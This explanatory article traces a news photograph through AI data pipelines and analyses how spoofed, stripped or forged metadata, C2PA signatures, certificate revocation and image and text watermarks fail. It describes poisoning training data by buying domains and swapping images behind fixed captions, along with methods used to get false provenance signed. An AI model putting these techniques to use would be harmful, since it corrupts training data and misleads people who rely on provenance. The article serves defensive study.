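# Spoofed, forged and strategic metadata as an attack surface for AI pipelines

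## What metadata do AI systems rely on, and who can change it?

Metadata is information attached to or published about content, such as its origin, date, licence, permissions or description. A photograph on a news site carries a caption, a credit, a date, a web address and perhaps a notice refusing its use in AI training. AI developers depend on these labels because they have too many files to look at one by one. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open image collection that automatic filters cut from 2.9 billion image–text pairs to 103.8 million.

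An AI system's pipeline is the series of steps by which it collects, filters and uses data, in training or while running. Labels enter at nearly every step, and most come from people the developer has never dealt with. If a pipeline acts on labels, they are part of what security researchers call its attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can interfere with it.

### The path of one photograph

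*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a work on models that handle images and text together, reproduces the text that a website attached to a news photograph. The text describes a worker clearing debris from the Taj Mahal Hotel in Balakot, Pakistan, on November 7, 2005. The route below combines steps from several real pipelines and uses this photograph as the example throughout.

A camera writes Exif data into the image file, including technical settings, the time and sometimes the location. A picture desk then fills in fields defined by the IPTC, the news industry's standards body, such as description, creator, credit line and copyright notice. A newer field covers data mining, and CEPIC, a picture-industry association, lists values for it that range from "Allowed" to a prohibition on AI training. Anyone with ordinary photo software can change all of this metadata.

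A newspaper that licenses the picture adds a second layer of metadata in the code of its web page. This includes the alt text, which stands in for the image when a reader cannot see it, and sometimes a machine-readable link to a licence. If that link differs from the one inside the image file, Google prefers the one in the page, according to IPTC's guide to Google Images. A newspaper's web developer can therefore override the agency's licence link without opening the image, so IPTC advises agencies to tell their customers how to fill in the page's metadata.

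Next, a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, visits the page. A well-behaved crawler first checks for an opt-out signal, a machine-readable statement refusing AI training or another AI use. This signal is most often in robots.txt, a file in which a site's operator lists what crawlers may visit. The photographer can't change that file, and neither can the agency unless it hosts the picture itself. The crawler also adds the date of its visit. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles from the public web archive Common Crawl, reports that the delay between publication and crawl varies. The Balakot picture therefore has at least three dates: when it was taken, when the page was published and when the page was crawled. A pipeline that keeps only the crawl date will date the picture years too late.

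The largest loss of information comes when someone turns the crawl into a dataset. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines this step for CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image–text pairs drawn from Common Crawl. From each image tag, the compilers kept the address of the image file and the alt text, but not the address of the page where the image appeared. The page address matters because newspapers often serve images through outside hosting companies, whose terms of service reveal nothing about the newspapers' own terms. Among samples from the 50 most common domains in a small English subset, 27.1% came from content delivery networks and another 18.6% from website hosting services. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open multimodal model, reports the same problem. The model's developers drop old crawls of a page if its owner opts out today, but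 the report says site-level opt-out filtering is not technically available where a dataset retains only an image-hosting address.

Filters then act on whatever labels remain, and a small difference in a label can decide a file's fate:

- The compilers of *LAION-5B* (2022), an earlier collection of 5.85 billion pairs, dropped images whose text ran to fewer than five characters.
- The pipeline for *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset for Indian languages, deletes a whole document if the file name or alt text of one image contains a word from a list of sexual or otherwise unsafe terms.
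- Aubin and colleagues removed 2.42 million images because their addresses belonged to blocked domains, including stock-photo agencies. If the Balakot picture sits on such an agency's server, it leaves the dataset here. A copy on a small newspaper's server passes the same filter.
- For *GPIC* (2026), the licence tag does the selecting. Its compilers took 110.6 million images from Flickr and Wikimedia, all tagged with permissive licences or as free of known restrictions. They kept the licence name, the attribution and the time of retrieval, and left the image addresses out of the release.

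Many dataset compilers don't publish images, only a list of web addresses and accompanying texts, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. The Japanese dataset *DEJIMA* (2025) is planned this way. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the caption in the list stays fixed, while the owner of the domain can change the image at any time. Someone who acquires the domain could therefore pair the Balakot caption with an unrelated picture. Doing so on purpose would be data poisoning, which means placing content in training data to change how the trained model behaves.

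The caption is the most important metadata during training, because the model learns to associate the picture with those words. Developers do not always trust the publisher's wording. *From Pixels to Prompts* recounts how the compilers of Conceptual Captions, an older dataset of about 3.3 million image-caption pairs, replaced names and other specifics with general terms, partly to protect the people named. Aubin and colleagues had four AI models write new captions. The publisher then no longer controls the caption, but the new one can lose detail. A captioning model can describe rubble and a worker, but unless a sign in the frame names the town, it has no reliable way to supply "Balakot" or "2005". The finished model also has no separate field to keep the photographer's credit, the licence or the opt-out attached to what it learned.

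The last system is an agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing or calling tools, to complete a task. If a user asks an agent for a picture of the damage in Balakot, it searches an index that has its own rules about which labels count. According to Google's documentation, its image search can read an image's creator, credit line, copyright notice, licence links and a code that marks AI-generated images. It can also read a signed record of the image's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was changed, if the signer's certificate comes from an approved authority. Google shows these details to human searchers, but an agent gets only those that its search tool passes on, which may be no more than a caption and a web address.

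### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Cryptographic hashes can help protect a label. A hash is a short value that software computes from the bytes of a file, so changing even one pixel of an image changes its hash. If a dataset's compiler publishes hashes alongside the image addresses, as Carlini and colleagues recommended, later users can check that each picture they download is the one originally listed. But a hash alone cannot reveal tampering by someone who can replace both the file and the published hash.

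A digital signature closes that gap. The signer holds two linked keys, a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. In the usual simplified account, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA gives, the signer hashes the file and encrypts the hash with the private key. A reader recovers that hash with the public key, hashes the file again and compares the two. If they match, the holder of the private key signed this exact file.

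That does not establish whose key it is. A certificate authority issues a certificate that binds a public key to identity information, as Microsoft explains in its engineering guidance. Software that checks signatures keeps a list of authorities it accepts, as browsers do when they check that a bank's website belongs to the bank. The assurance depends on how well the authority checks identities and how well the signer protects the private key.

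### Signed and unsigned labels

Nearly all the labels on the Balakot picture's route are unsigned. Exif and IPTC fields, licence tags, alt text and robots.txt are plain text that anyone with access to the file or the page can edit without leaving a trace. The main technical standard for signed metadata is published by C2PA, an industry coalition, under the name Content Credentials. It stores provenance statements in a signed block called a manifest. A manifest can hold information that would otherwise go into IPTC or Exif fields, and C2PA (2025) says the advantage is that the information can be attributed to a particular actor. If someone alters a signed statement, the signature fails verification.

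Signing does nothing to stop a person from deleting the whole manifest. Two other techniques can help to recover it:

- A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself, usually imperceptible, that a detector can read.
- A fingerprint is an identifier computed from content and compared with a database to find the same or similar content.

NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), joint guidance with the agency's Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, describes supplementing signed metadata with invisible watermarks and fingerprints. Neither is fully reliable. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, notes that watermark detectors produce false alarms and misses, and that two visibly different files can share a fingerprint. Software also struggles to detect visible watermarks, such as an agency's logo across a picture. Lee and colleagues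 checked the watermark scores published with LAION-5B against 1,308 images that they had labelled by hand. At the standard threshold, only 34% of the flagged images had a watermark, and the scores caught only 51% of the watermarked images.

Much of the copyright information in web images is also stored in Exif metadata, which is easier to lose than a caption or a visible notice. Among the 47.7 million English-captioned CommonPool images still accessible to them, Lee and colleagues found about 1.22 million with some copyright notice or claim. For roughly nine in ten of these, the evidence included the Exif copyright field. Fewer than 100,000 had a notice in the caption, and fewer than 40,000 had a legible one in the image itself. A pipeline that discards Exif data when it ingests images would miss most of these notices and claims.

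### Four questions that one label can blur together

Suppose the agency signs the Balakot picture today and a checking tool reports the signature as valid. That result is relevant to four separate questions but answers at most two of them.

*Is the file unchanged?* The hash and the signature deal with this well, counting from the moment of signing.

*Who signed it?* The certificate deals with this, as far as the reader trusts the authority behind it.

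Cryptography cannot show whether a metadata statement is true. C2PA disclaims any judgement on whether provenance data is true, and Young and colleagues emphasise how far the reader trusts the signer. The Balakot picture predates the C2PA standard, so any manifest on it must have been added later, and the year 2005 in that manifest would depend on the signer's word. A trusted timestamp would not confirm that year, since it proves only that the file existed when someone stamped it. Young and colleagues list false information in retroactively added credentials among the known attacks.

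Whether the signer had the right to make the statement is a matter of law and contract. The creator, copyright owner, supplier and licensor of a picture may be four different parties, IPTC notes in its user guide, and law or agreement can overrule what the rights fields contain. When a field is blank, CEPIC stresses, the absence of a prohibition does not amount to permission. Licence labels on datasets also need care. In the table of sources for MONET, the licence entry for one collection of Flickr photographs reads "MIT (metadata)", so the permission covers the metadata, not the pictures. Aubin and colleagues add that their exclusion filters are "not a representation of legal clearance".

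Most of the confusion about labels comes from treating a good result on the file and signer checks as if it also settled truth and rights. A pipeline can automate the first two checks, but accepting what a label says about truth and rights requires some outside reason to believe the person who wrote it.

### How labels go wrong, and at whose hands

Stripping is removing metadata or a watermark, by accident or on purpose. For example, a newspaper's publishing system strips a picture when it deletes the IPTC fields to save a little bandwidth.

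Forgery is making a label or watermark that falsely appears to come from a legitimate source, for example by pasting the Content Credentials icon onto an image that has no manifest.

Spoofing is presenting a false identity, such as when a scraper gives a website the name of a well-known search engine's crawler instead of its own.

Strategic metadata consists of labels chosen for their effect on whoever reads them. Unlike spoofed or forged metadata, it need not be false. A shop that fills its alt text with popular search terms may write nothing untrue, but the text still serves blind readers badly. The practice is common enough that IPTC's user guide advises against writing alt text for search ranking.

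Different people and systems can leave the same trace in a file for different reasons. If a picture's hash no longer matches the one in the dataset list, an attacker may have bought the domain and swapped the image. The site may also have resized its pictures, a harmless change that Carlini and colleagues acknowledge would fail a hash check, or the photographer may have replaced the picture with a blank one to keep it out of training sets. In all three cases, the mismatch is a sound reason to leave the file out, but it is very weak evidence of an attack. Credits may likewise be missing because a thief removed them to hide the source or because a content management system removes them by default. A defence aimed only at malice will miss careless changes, but treating every irregularity as hostile will penalise the people the labels exist to protect.

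| Label | Decisions it affects | Who can write or change it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Where to fetch the file; which site's terms and blocklists apply | Domain owner, hosting company | Domain changes hands; image changes; host hides the publisher |
| Caption or alt text | What a model learns the image shows; safety filtering; search results | Page author, dataset compiler, captioning model | Error, falsehood, wording chosen for search rank |
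| Date | How recent the content is; order of events | Camera, editor, website, crawler | Crawl or upload date passes for the date of the event |
| Licence tag | Whether to include or redistribute the file | Uploader, page author, dataset compiler | Writer lacks the rights; page overrides file; licence covers only the list |
| Opt-out signal | Whether to crawl or train | Site operator; rights holder, inside the file | Lost along with the page address or file metadata; arrives after the crawl |
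| Signed manifest | Whether to accept a stated origin and edit history | Only the signer can write it; anyone can delete it | Stripping; false statement under a valid signature; misleading certificate |
| Watermark | Whether to exclude a file; recovery of lost provenance | Whoever can run the embedding software | Removal, forgery, detector error |
| Fingerprint | Whether a file duplicates a known one | Operator of the database | Different images match; altered copies escape |

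## What does a signed provenance record prove, and how have false ones been signed?

A C2PA manifest ties a set of statements to a file with a hash, and a signature protects the statements. In 2025 and 2026 people obtained valid signatures on false statements without breaking the hash or the signature. They exploited weaknesses outside the cryptography, such as cameras that accept the wrong inputs and checking tools that don't look for revoked certificates.

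### Inside a manifest

If the picture agency signed the Balakot photograph today, its software would first write a list of statements, which C2PA calls assertions. These can include the camera, the edits and a thumbnail. There are 20 standard types, and custom ones are allowed, but only two are compulsory. One records actions and must include either "created" or "opened". An honest agency would choose "opened", because the picture has existed since 2005. The other compulsory assertion is the hard binding, a hash that links the manifest to this file.

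The record could also include the year 2005, copied from the file's IPTC fields. Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) separates assertions that the signer "created" from those that its software "gathered", so a careful reader can tell what the agency itself states from what it passed along.

The software then lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each, and signs the claim. If the agency wants a trusted date, it sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, an outside service that signs that hash together with the current time. In symbols, with H for the hash function:

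- h = H(B), where B is the part of the file that the hard binding covers. One of the assertions holds h.
- C is the claim. It contains H(a₁), …, H(aₙ) for the assertions a₁ to aₙ.
- s = Sign(k, C), where k is the signer's private key.
- T = Sign(k′, (H(s), t)), where k′ is the timestamp authority's key and t is the time.

If someone repaints the rubble in the picture, the image bytes B change and no longer match the hash h. Correcting h changes the assertion that contains it, so that assertion no longer matches its own hash in the claim C. Correcting C invalidates the signature s, and making a new signature requires the key k. The date is less well protected, because the timestamp T covers s but nothing in C refers to T.

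When a newspaper crops the signed picture, its software can write a second manifest and keep the agency's as an "ingredient", so the file includes a record of its history. A validator compares only the newest manifest with the file. It can confirm that the agency's manifest is intact, but it can't check that manifest's hash against the uncropped picture, which is no longer in the file. Later signers may also redact some earlier assertions, such as a location, but not the record of actions or the hard binding.

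### What the certificate identifies

C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the type that websites use, but keeps its own trust list of authorities that may issue them. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, removed named people from several parts of the standard. Since then, the trust list has been meant for certificates held by hardware and software, so a signature that passes against it usually identifies a camera model or an editing program. If a pipeline needs to know whether a particular agency signed a picture, the specification lets it add the agency's own certificate to a private list.

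A validator can report several levels of success:

| Result | What the validator found | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed manifest | The contents follow the specification's rules | Whether the signature is good |
| Valid manifest | The signature matches the claim, the certificate was in date, and no revocation turned up | Whether the validator looked for a revocation online; whether any accepted authority stands behind the signer |
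| Trusted manifest | In addition, the certificate leads back to an authority on the validator's list | Whether the statements are true; whether the product signed only what it should have |
| Valid asset | The manifest is valid or trusted, and the parts of the file that the hash covers are unchanged | Changes to the parts that the hash leaves out |

Even the best combination of these results shows only that a particular key signed particular bytes, not that the assertions are true. Google warns users of its Photos app that Content Credentials do not reveal whether a picture is real or fake. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that a valid manifest can name a human author while a watermark in the same image marks it as AI-generated.

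A pipeline that stores only "C2PA: yes" discards most of the distinctions in the table. The difference between "valid" and "trusted" is especially easy to lose because the words mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. Anyone can generate a key and a certificate and use them to produce a valid manifest, but a trusted result also requires an outside authority.

### The Nikon Z6 III

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released firmware that added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera, describing the function as a beta. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture from another camera with C2PA switched off. A public online validator accepted the result. Within weeks, Horshack also made the Z6 III sign a wholly AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

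Horshack neither extracted the private key nor attacked the cryptography. Nikon had assumed that anything reaching the signing step came from the camera's own sensor, which was false in at least one situation. The natural fix is for the camera to sign only what it can confirm the origin of, and PetaPixel suggested a version of this at the time.

Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. That stopped new certificates from being issued, but cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. Later that month, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their credentials along with Horshack, and the email told them that the records on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

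Revoking a certificate works only if validators check for the revocation. The tools available in September had code for this check but did not run it by default, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*. When Horshack turned the check on, his forged images failed validation. He asked the maintainers of one widely used open-source tool to make the check standard.

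Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, they found that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, correctly reported it as invalid, but neither tool showed the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

### Can better hardware keep false pictures from being signed?

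To keep weak devices from signing, Google issues certificates only to phones that pass its security checks. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes the system on the Pixel 10. The phone generates its signing key inside a separate security chip that resists attempts to copy the key. Before certifying the key, Google's servers check that the phone is genuine, that it started up with an approved version of Android, and that the request came from a registered app. They also check how recently the phone's owner installed security patches. The Pixel Camera app holds Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines.

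Lynch and Hanna say that any claim the phone signs depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need current patches. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image that passed validation as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. He also posted a forged video that YouTube labelled as captured with a camera, though he says the label later disappeared.

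A secure chip therefore does not establish where the data it signs came from. It only keeps the key from leaving the phone, which prevents someone from signing pictures on a laptop. In the Nikon failure, too, the signature did not establish the data's origin, though the cause was different. Google's post suggests that future assurance levels, which the company is working on with C2PA, could help by putting protection deeper into the hardware.

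Google gives each Pixel photograph its own key and certificate so that nobody can link an anonymous picture to one that the same person posted under their own name. This privacy matters, especially for people photographing abuses by their own governments, but separate keys also prevent a checker who discovers one forged picture from using its key to find others from the same phone.

Apple has taken a similar direction with Reference Image, a feature announced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026 that signs photo data at the pixel level at the moment of capture. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomes it after more than a decade of arguing for such features in cameras. Signing at capture should leave fewer places to substitute other data between the sensor and the signature. It cannot help with a photograph of a screen,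 because the sensor data are genuine. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the company's technology can detect this case by verifying that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a display. The service covers only still images, and a staged scene would pass the check because it is also three-dimensional.

### An independent analysis of the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, Hacker Factor and the NSA, examined the C2PA standard itself, whereas the Nikon and Android cases concern particular devices. Their full study covers version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of C2PA's product certification programme. They call it the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA.

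They judge the system against five goals. C2PA's specifications, on their reading, claim the first two, and the authors argue that any provenance system also needs the other three:

1. *Claim integrity*: validators detect tampering with the credentials.
2. *Weak file integrity*: validators detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.
3. *Timestamp agreement*: the signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp.
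4. *Validator consistency*: validators that use the same version of the specification and the same trust lists agree on whether a claim is valid.
5. *Strong file integrity*: validators detect a change to any bit of the file, including metadata outside the manifest.

Part of the study uses formal methods, in which researchers write a protocol as a mathematical model, specify what an attacker can do to the messages, and use software to search for runs in which a security goal fails. This can expose a design flaw before anyone finds a faulty product. The study concludes that C2PA meets none of the five goals.

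This verdict is less sweeping than it sounds, because the five failures are not independent. According to the paper, one gap, the optional check for revoked certificates, is enough to defeat all five goals. Anyone who controls a compromised key can sign false records, which the remaining safeguards then protect. C2PA could also fairly object that it never promised the last three goals. But a newsroom or dataset compiler who sees a date and a location beside a valid signature will probably assume that the signature protects both.

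A signer can attach a statement from the certificate authority that the signing certificate had not been revoked when the file was signed. If the file has no usable statement, version 2.3 of the C2PA specification lets the validator choose whether to ask the authority online. C2PA made this optional to protect privacy, since the query can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. A validator that skips the query records an informational code, not a failure, and can still find the manifest valid.

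Golaszewski and colleagues want the revocation check to be compulsory and think C2PA has chosen the less private way of doing it. The alternative is to download a whole revocation list, so that the request doesn't single out one certificate. C2PA forbids signing software to use these lists because they can be large and slow to download. That is a real drawback for someone checking one picture on a phone, but a company that checks millions of files could download each list once and reuse it, so the objection about size seems much weaker for an AI pipeline.

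The formal analysis found that the signing device and the validator can disagree on the trusted timestamp, because the timestamp covers the signature but the signed claim does not include the timestamp. Someone can therefore replace the timestamp without detection. The researchers demonstrated this by altering the date on a test image, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might have been changed. An honest authority stamps only the present moment, so a replacement should normally make a picture look newer than it is, not older. That still matters when two parties dispute who published first. The researchers propose putting evidence of the time inside the signed assertions.

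**Unprotected regions.** Some bytes have to stay outside the hash, such as the checksums in certain file formats, which software must correct after inserting the manifest. C2PA also allows exclusions for privacy, so that a photographer can later remove a location without invalidating the signature. Google excluded GPS data from the hash on the Pixel 10 Pro. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. They recommend protecting the whole file and handling redactions with additional signatures.

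This weakness can also undermine a genuine timestamp. In October 2026, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) showed a lottery ticket bearing the winning numbers, with a valid trusted timestamp from hours before the draw. Buchanan had altered the picture afterwards. None of the validators he could find flagged anything unusual. He considered recommending that C2PA drop exclusions but decided against it because some file formats need them. He suggests instead that the specification list exactly which parts of each format a signer may exclude, and that validators enforce the list. This is less ambitious than strong file integrity, and probably easier to adopt.

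Validators have disagreed on files other than Horshack's image. Golaszewski and colleagues report conflicting results about validity and about whether AI had generated an image. They attribute the conflicts to overly liberal policies and missing information, such as which version of the specification a manifest follows. Such conflicts can easily arise under version 2.3, because a validator has to support only one version and may skip elements it does not recognise, processing the rest as if the skipped elements were absent.

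**Expiry.** An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The authors attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and they note that US law requires election officials to keep certain records for 22 months. Under the specification, a manifest stops validating when its certificate expires unless it has a trusted timestamp, which lets the validator judge the certificate as of the stamped time. Someone can add the timestamp later, provided the certificate is still in date. Pixel 10 phones can stamp pictures offline using a protected internal clock, although Buchanan, who has not tested this, is sceptical of relying on a device to certify its own time.

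A pipeline that treats all failures alike would discard the Arizona image as though someone had tampered with it. The specification gives expiry and altered content different failure codes, so a developer who keeps the codes can avoid this mistake.

### What does certification check?

C2PA's main institutional response to such problems is its conformance programme. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to the programmes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. Makers of signing products and validators, along with certificate authorities, enter a legal agreement with C2PA and submit evidence that they meet its requirements. The programme opened with two security levels, which are not part of version 2.3 of the specification, so a product does not gain a level merely by following the newer text. The certificate records the signer's level, so a pipeline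 can treat a picture from a Level 2 camera differently from one signed by a Level 1 app.

C2PA and its critics give accounts of how much the programme examines that are hard to reconcile. C2PA describes an evidence-based process in which the certificate authority analyses both a product's architecture and the security of its implementation. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme certifies products "without technical review or defined requirements". In their shorter paper, they add that certification relies largely on self-reported compliance and that nobody examines a product's functionality or source code.

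Some of the disagreement comes from treating products that sign and products that validate as one group. C2PA has published security requirements for products that sign, and Google's account of the Pixel 10 describes substantial checks before it issues a certificate. The paper's more specific complaint is that the programme defines no security requirements for validators. The evidence supports this complaint, since conforming validators accepted a revoked certificate and displayed a false location. C2PA states that the programme "allows for" third-party testing, which is weaker than the independent audits the paper recommends. The paper covers an early version of the programme, which C2PA may have tightened since.

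The specification has changed steadily, though not always in the direction that the critics want:

| Version | Relevant changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, January 2024 | Introduced the C2PA trust list, for certificates issued to hardware and software |
| 2.1, September 2024 | Defined well-formed, valid and trusted manifests; added a separate trust list for timestamp authorities; introduced a way to add a timestamp after signing; according to C2PA, addressed all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities |
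| 2.2, May 2025 | Replaced the method for adding a timestamp after signing with one that can also add revocation information; allowed a common type of hash to leave out ordinary metadata |
| 2.3, January 2026 | Let signers declare which version of the specification they used; extended exclusion ranges in another type of hash; kept the online revocation check optional |
| 2.4, April 2026 | Addressed none of the concerns of Golaszewski and colleagues, by their account |

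The authors say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions. The new version field in 2.3 fits their complaint about missing information, but it is optional, so a manifest can still omit it and leave a validator without that information. Buchanan was still citing version 2.4 of the specification in October 2026.

These cases don't show how common forged credentials are. C2PA's security document lists threats and countermeasures but doesn't estimate how likely each threat is. Horshack, Buchanan and the Golaszewski team all announced their forgeries, but someone using one for fraud would not. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. That advice seems right, because a single successful forgery in those areas can do serious harm and forgers have a strong incentive to attempt one. When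 C2PA is used to sort a large image collection, a few false manifests among millions may do little damage unless someone placed them there deliberately.

Developers can use the current specification to close the gap that the Nikon case exposed. It permits a validator to query the certificate authority about every file whose signing certificate supports this. Querying takes time and may let an observer learn which files the developer is checking.

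## What happens when provenance data is stripped, and can watermarks fill the gap?

A checker can examine a manifest only if the file still has one, and much of what people do to images online removes it. Several AI companies therefore also add a watermark, a signal in the pixels, sound or words that can survive changes to the file around it. Watermarks recover some of what stripping removes, but a detector can miss a mark, report one in unmarked content, or find a genuine mark that someone has copied from elsewhere.

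### How files lose their manifests

If the picture agency signs the Balakot photograph and a newspaper uploads it to its publishing system, the system decodes the image into a grid of pixels, shrinks it to fit the page and writes a new file. The manifest was a separate block of data in the old file, so it is lost unless the system's code copies it. Copying alone would not help much, because the hash in the manifest would not match the resized picture. The newspaper would have to sign a new manifest that lists the agency's manifest as an ingredient, which takes a certificate and extra engineering.

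OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as ways an image can lose its metadata. A screenshot loses it because the device makes a new image from what is on the screen without reading the original file.

A missing manifest is therefore weak evidence about origin. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of AI-generated images and 99% of camera photographs reach a checker without a manifest. Finding no manifest then multiplies the odds that an image is a photograph by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A checker who started at a 50% probability that the image was a photograph would move to about 52%.

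OpenAI's guide *Content provenance* likewise advises developers who use the company's checking service to treat a "not detected" result as an absence of evidence. The image may have lost its metadata, come from an older OpenAI model, or come from another company's model, which the service does not look for.

Two tests from 2025 give some idea of how social platforms handle provenance data. The Washington Post uploaded one AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any notice that the video was not real. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, published 516 AI-generated test posts across several platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. One video is a small sample, and both tests predate the marking laws that took effect in 2026. The tests also measured only what viewers see, so a platform that displayed nothing could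 still have kept the manifest in the file, where a pipeline could read it.

### From a watermark back to the manifest

A watermark has room for very little data, so it often holds only an identifier. If the agency uses one for the Balakot picture, recovery works as follows:

1. The agency's software signs a manifest, embeds an identifier in the pixels and stores a copy of the manifest in a database under that identifier.
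2. The newspaper resizes the picture. The manifest disappears, but the pixels still carry the mark.
3. A checker's software reads the identifier and fetches the manifest from the database.
4. The checker verifies the signature on the manifest and compares the picture with the thumbnail inside it.

The last step gives less assurance than ordinary validation. The signature still shows who signed the manifest, but the resized file cannot match the manifest's hash, so only the watermark connects the file to the manifest. Young and colleagues still think the combination can provide what they call high-confidence validation, as long as a secure system created and signed the manifest.

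Young and colleagues rate fingerprints lower than watermarks. They conclude that fingerprinting cannot give high-confidence results and is expensive at scale. However, nobody needs to alter the picture in advance, so an agency could register its whole archive and recognise copies already in circulation. They recommend fingerprinting for investigators who examine important cases by hand. Both methods also need someone to run the database of manifests, and Young and colleagues leave open whether the industry should share one collection or link many.

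### How a detector decides

In a simple image watermark, the owner chooses a secret pattern of, say, 32 bits, and software adjusts the pixels slightly so that a decoder can read the pattern back. The decoder returns 32 bits for any image, marked or not, so the detector counts how many match the owner's pattern. It reports a watermark if this count, S, reaches a threshold t.

In an unmarked image, each bit matches by luck half the time, like a coin toss. The chance of a false alarm is therefore

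P(S ≥ t) = [C(32, t) + C(32, t+1) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³²,

where C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 32. A marked image scores 32 if nobody has touched it. Editing flips some of the bits, and the detector misses the mark when more than 32 − t of them flip. If each bit flips independently, the trade looks like this:

| Threshold t | False alarms per million unmarked images | Marks missed if editing flips 10% of bits | Marks missed if editing flips 20% of bits |
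|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3,500 | 0.3% | 17% |
| 26 | 268 | 3.6% | 46% |
| 28 | 10 | 21% | 80% |

The best threshold depends on the task. A developer who screens 100 million unmarked images would wrongly flag about 350,000 of them at a threshold of 24. Raising the threshold to 28 would reduce that to about 1,000, but the developer would then miss most marked images that had been heavily edited.

Recovering a manifest is harder than detecting one known pattern, because the decoder has to compare its 32 bits with every identifier in the database. If the database holds a million random identifiers and a match requires at least 28 bits to agree, an unmarked picture will match about ten of them by chance. A working system therefore needs longer identifiers, or spare bits for correcting errors.

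### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to use the model's choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A language model normally makes such a choice using a random number. With a watermark, it computes the number from a secret key and the preceding few words, so anyone who has the key can recompute it later.

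The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method of this kind in 2022, and Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a recent version. For each candidate word w, which the model gives probability p, the key produces a number r between 0 and 1. The model then writes the word with the highest value of r^(1/p). Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have probability 0.5, and the key gives them 0.9 and 0.6. Since 0.9² = 0.81 is higher than 0.6² = 0.36, the model writes "overcast". Over many keys, the model chooses each word half the time, so the method need not make the writing worse. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, and a detector tests whether the values across a passage are higher than chance would explain. Mistral compares this to predicting coin tosses, where the chance of guessing twelve in a row is 1 in 4,096.

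If the key settles every choice, the model may give the same answer each time someone repeats a prompt. Mistral addresses this by keeping several hidden sets of keys and picking one for each request. In OpenAI's method, textGrain, the key changes the odds without deciding the outcome. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper interview with textGrain's lead researcher, Li Xiang, illustrates this with the words "warm" and "cold". If the two are equally likely, half of the keys might raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across keys stays at 50%. OpenAI's researchers use entropy to measure how much randomness each key removes, and they limit that amount.

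A watermark detector needs enough text in which the model had a real choice of words. Anthropic points out that only one word can follow "Principia" in the title of Newton's most famous book, so a watermark can't influence that word. Computer code has the same problem in many places. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's figures for writing about psychology. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

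Mistral reports detecting 91–95% of watermarked 256-token passages at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and its method outperformed textGrain in its own tests. In OpenAI's tests, textGrain did at least as well as the alternatives tried, including Google's SynthID for text. Each company chose the text for its own comparison, so the rankings deserve some scepticism.

A false-alarm rate of 1% can also mean that most positive results are wrong, if few of the passages checked are watermarked. If a publisher checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens and only 10 have the watermark, the detector will find about 8 of those and wrongly flag about 10 of the others.

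### What does it take to remove a watermark?

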